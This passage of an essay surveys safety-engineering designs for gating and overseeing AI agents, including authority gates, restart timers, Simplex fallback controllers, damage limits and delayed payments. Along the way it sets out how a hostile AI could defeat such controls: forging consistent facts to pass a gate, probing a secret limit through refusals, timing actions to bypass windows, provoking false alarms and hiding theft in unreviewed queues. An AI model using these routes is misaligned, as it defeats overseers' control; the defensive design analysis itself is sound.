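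Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, defends a broader version. An agent may act only if a gate can establish from current information that the agent has the authority to do so. An earlier approval doesn't count, because circumstances may have changed. Before a transfer, for example, the gate might check the status of the recipient's account, the transfer limit and a risk indicator. It refuses a transfer that is over the limit. If any of these facts is missing or too uncertain, the gate halts, looks for better information and tries again. Fernandez concludes that in safety-critical systems "halting is always preferable to acting without constructible authority".

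Even this rule allows some uncertainty. In Fernandez's example, the threshold is 0.2, so the gate accepts a risk indicator with an uncertainty of 0.1 and halts at 0.35. Fernandez expects a subversive system to leave missing or inconsistent information, which would cause a halt, but a system that forged a complete and consistent set of facts would pass. Fernandez also acknowledges that an agent may stay halted indefinitely if the missing information never arrives.

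### Systems with no safe stopped state

If a flight controller stops in mid-air, the aircraft keeps moving. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* that restarting a controller to remove an attacker can itself cause an accident, because the controller sends no commands while it restarts. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 60 metres during a two-second restart.

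The danger of stopping depends on how quickly the physical system can become unsafe. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the effect of repeated restarts as negligible for slow processes such as temperature control, but larger for unstable systems such as aircraft. For an aircraft, the safe response to doubt is usually to land, and something has to keep flying the plane until then.

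### How opponents can exploit a stop

An opponent who can trigger a stop can deny service to everyone who relies on the system. *How to end password reuse on the web* (2018) describes a scheme in which a website checks with other sites whether a user's new password is too similar to one the user has there. If any site reports that it is, the website rejects the password. A malicious site could therefore report every new password as too similar and block acceptable ones.

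The paper's remedy is to test the sites. The directory that passes on the questions can send a question whose correct answer is known to be no, and remove any site that answers yes. Overseers could likewise test a monitor by sending it actions they know to be harmless, as long as the monitor can't distinguish these from real ones.

Frequent stops also give staff a reason to switch the gate off. Suppose a strict gate blocks 99% of harmful actions, but staff bypass it 10% of the time to get their work done. If harmful actions are equally likely at any time, the gate blocks only 89% of them. A gate that blocks 95% and is always on would do better. An adversary that could tell when the strict gate was off could wait for those times, and might cause false alarms so that staff bypass it more often.

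### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can disclose the information it is meant to protect. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them when combined with earlier answers. A user asks for the sum and learns it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

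If the largest number were 7, the auditor could safely say so, because the user would not know which of the three it was. The auditor has to refuse only if the largest number is 5, since all three must then be 5. The refusal therefore reveals every number in the database.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed an auditor that decides whether to refuse by using only the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the secret data. The user already has this information and could have predicted each refusal, so refusals reveal nothing new. In the example, a sum of 15 is consistent with three fives, so this auditor refuses to give the largest number whatever the data are. The drawback is that it also refuses when the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, although the answer would have been harmless.

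A gate that blocks an AI system's actions can leak information in the same way. Suppose the gate refuses payments above a secret limit, set in whole dollars from $1 to $1,024. The system can find the limit in ten attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Publishing the limit avoids the leak, because the system then learns nothing new from a refusal. But some safeguards work only while their details are secret. For those, the overseer can end the run after the first refusal. This prevents the search, but a false alarm then ends the whole run instead of blocking a single action.

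### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons have long faced a conflict between making them work on demand and making them fail safely. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, US policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon, but never detonate because of an accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible".

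Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Letting lower-level commanders launch weapons makes a launch order more likely to be carried out, but Arceneaux argues that doing this early in a crisis endangers strategic stability. The US also added permissive action links, which prevent someone who gets hold of a weapon from using it without authorisation.

Engineers reduced the conflict between reliability and safety by setting different requirements for different conditions. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that in normal conditions a weapon must work reliably, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating prematurely over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the weapon no longer has to work, but it must stay safe, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of detonating per accident.

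Two mechanisms make this possible:

- **A unique signal.** Switches keep energy away from the critical parts until they receive a signal that shows human intent and is very unlikely to arise by accident. Engineers saw the need for this after a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and two bombs fell out. A bomb that falls by accident experiences much the same conditions as one that a crew drops deliberately.
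- **A weak link.** Designers choose a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and make sure that it fails permanently before the switches do. A fire may eventually destroy the switches, but by then the weapon can't work.

An overseer could apply the weak-link principle by making an AI system lose the ability to act before its safeguards fail. For example, a company could keep an agent's payment keys in a device that erases them if anyone tampers with the gate. An opponent could still stop all payments by triggering the device. The unique signal is harder to adapt from nuclear weapons to AI, because in nuclear design it only has to be hard to produce by accident, whereas an AI system might deliberately steal or imitate it.

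### Correct work that fail-closed rules rejected

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fail-closed rules on AI coding agents. Its system divides a task between a controller, a worker and a reviewer. A central gateway records a step as complete only if the identifiers for the task, the code and the report all match, and otherwise rejects it.

The agents had 30 minutes to fix each of a set of real software problems. A separate test then checked the code, whether or not the gateway had accepted it:

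| Setup | Correct fixes |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent and independent reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed the required process, although seven produced a correct fix. Eight failed because of mismatches or errors in the code records and reports, six because of problems with start-up or identifiers, three while trying to recover from communication problems, and two because an agent broke a rule.

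The study was small, and the researchers cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing interim results, so they describe it as exploratory. They also did not measure how many bad changes LoopSkill would accept. The results therefore show the drawbacks of the rules in this setting, but not how much protection the rules gave.

Many of the failures came from asking a language model to fill in exact technical details, such as a file's digital fingerprint. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the checks but having ordinary software supply these details. This could reduce false stops without loosening the rules.

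### Masking faults with several copies

Replication lets a system keep running when part of it fails, but only while the faults stay within the designers' assumptions, which may be a limit on how many parts fail or a list of which parts could fail together.

Using different versions of the software can make shared flaws less common, but it divides the development budget. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives a simple model in which a program's reliability is

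R = e^(−C/E)

where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on developing it. If C is 1 and E is 10, a single program is 90.5% reliable. Three programs that each get a third of the effort are only 74.1% reliable. Even if they fail independently, their majority vote is right only 83.3% of the time. Voting does better than the single program only if the total budget is more than about twice as large. But if a perfect check could pick out a correct answer from any of the three, the reliability would be 98.3% on the original budget.

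Al Maruf and colleagues describe BFT++, a design that runs different versions of a controller's software so that an attack that works on one version crashes another. The crash exposes the intruder and triggers recovery from a backup. In the worst case, the attacker has control for two control cycles and recovery takes two more, so a physical system that can tolerate four disrupted cycles stays safe. This works against break-ins, but an AI system that was already in charge could give harmful commands without crashing anything.

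### Handing control to something simpler

Sha's 2001 paper describes the Simplex architecture, which uses a complex controller and keeps a simple, trusted one as a backup. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. In its example, a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the final answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

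With physical systems, it may be impossible to tell whether each command is correct. The designer instead identifies the states from which the simple backup controller can still keep the system safe, called the recovery region, and has the system reject any command that might take it outside that region. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its backup controller can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The backup needs 75 metres to stop, so it has to take over at least that far from an obstacle. Foo compares waiting until the safety limit to hand over control to braking just before hitting a wall.

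The Boeing 777 uses a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha says the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range the simpler one can handle.

Sha lists three conditions for the design. The complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them, the simple one must run in time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the design allows for. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues add that the guarantee applies only if the system starts in a state that the simple component can handle. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, use checks while the system runs instead of verifying the simple component in advance.

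Simplex is promising against a hostile AI system because it doesn't depend on the complex controller's intentions. But it needs a precise definition of safety and a simpler controller that can maintain it. Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a company can recover from a bad contract. There may also be no simple program that can take over from an AI system negotiating contracts, in which case the only fallback is to stop negotiating.

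### Returning to a good state

A self-stabilizing system always returns to correct operation after a finite number of steps, whatever state it starts in. In *Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems*, Ghosh (1990) credits Edsger Dijkstra with first showing, in 1974, that such systems are possible.

In one of Dijkstra's designs, machines in a ring take turns, for example to use a shared printer. Suppose there are three machines, each storing 0, 1 or 2. The first machine has a turn if its number equals the last machine's, and ends its turn by adding 1 to its number, with 2 going back to 0. Each of the others has a turn if its number differs from the previous machine's, and ends its turn by copying that machine's number.

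Normally exactly one machine has a turn. Suppose a fault changes the numbers to 0, 1, 0, so that all three have a turn at once:

| Machine that moves first | New numbers | Machine that now has a turn |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | Third |
| Second | 0, 0, 0 | First |
| Third | 0, 1, 1 | Second |

The system recovers in one step whichever machine moves first, and no machine has to detect the fault. However, all three machines could have used the printer before the system recovered. Self-stabilization therefore allows safety violations during recovery, and an opponent who keeps changing the numbers can prevent the system from ever recovering.

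Another approach is to restart the system before an attacker has time to do serious damage. In Abdi and colleagues' design, a separate hardware timer forces each restart, and the system reloads its software from memory that nobody can change while the system is running. It then briefly disconnects from outside networks while trusted code calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to make the physical system unsafe, and sets the timer to force the next restart before then.

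Suppose a tank must stay at or below 100°C, and an attacker could heat it by at most 1°C per minute. A restart takes two minutes, and the temperature may rise another 3°C after the trusted controller turns off the heat. If the tank is at 70°C, the next restart has to begin within 25 minutes. At 96°C, even an immediate restart could let the tank exceed 100°C, so the trusted controller stays in charge and cools the tank first. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) describes the same method for a drone. An attacker steers the drone towards a forbidden zone, but a timer forces a restart and a safety controller brings the drone back before it reaches the zone.

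Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software contains no malicious components, although it may have flaws. If an AI model in that software is the problem, reloading the software brings the problem back. But the timer calculation allows for the worst possible commands, so the method could still protect the tank if the AI model had no part in the trusted code and could not alter the timer, the stored software or the sensor readings.

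### Limits on total damage

An overseer can also limit how much harm a system can do, without having to judge each action. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a hospital patient request more painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe even if the patient keeps pressing the button. A limit on the total dose can ensure this.

A company might let an AI agent issue up to 50 refunds a day of at most $100 each. If every refund passes through a gate that enforces these limits, the agent can't give away more than $5,000 a day, however capable it is. But the company also needs a limit across all its agents, because 200 copies could together give away $1 million a day.

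Limits can apply to information too. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private data and answers a limited number of questions from an outsider with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 100 answers can't reveal all of a random 256-bit key, though they could still reveal a damaging yes-or-no fact. A limit works best when harm grows with the quantity it limits, as it does with money.

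### Delayed and reversible actions

A delay gives overseers time to find evidence that was not available when the system acted. A company could hold each payment for 24 hours, or keep deleted files for 30 days. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the system can't release the payments or permanently erase the files. It doesn't help with a secret that has already leaked, or with harm that appears only after the waiting period.

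The overseer also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews an action in time. Suppose reviewers can check 500 payments a day, and an agent submits 10,000. If unreviewed payments go ahead automatically, the agent can hide a theft among the 9,500 that nobody checks. If they expire instead, the theft fails, but the agent can block the company's legitimate payments by flooding the queue. Limiting how many payments each agent may submit would reduce both problems.

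### Which alternatives still need a final stop

Most of these methods make stops less frequent or less urgent, but still need one for cases they can't handle:

| Method | Can it withstand a strong adversary? | Final stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Only if the adversary can't corrupt more copies than the design allows | Needed if the copies can't reach a safe decision |
| Simple controller | Yes, if the adversary can't alter the controller or the switch | Not needed if the controller can keep the system safe |
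| Self-stabilization | Not if the interference continues | Needed to end the interference |
| Periodic restart | Yes, if the timer and trusted code are secure and physical damage takes time | Needed if each restart brings back a harmful system |
| Damage limit | Yes, if it covers every relevant action and the permitted harm is tolerable | Needed when the system reaches the limit |
| Delay or reversal | Only if someone detects the harm in time | Needed for actions that nobody has reviewed |

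The final stop can be limited to part of the system. A refund agent that reaches its daily limit can keep answering customers' questions, and an aircraft can reject an AI system's commands while a simpler controller flies it to an airport.
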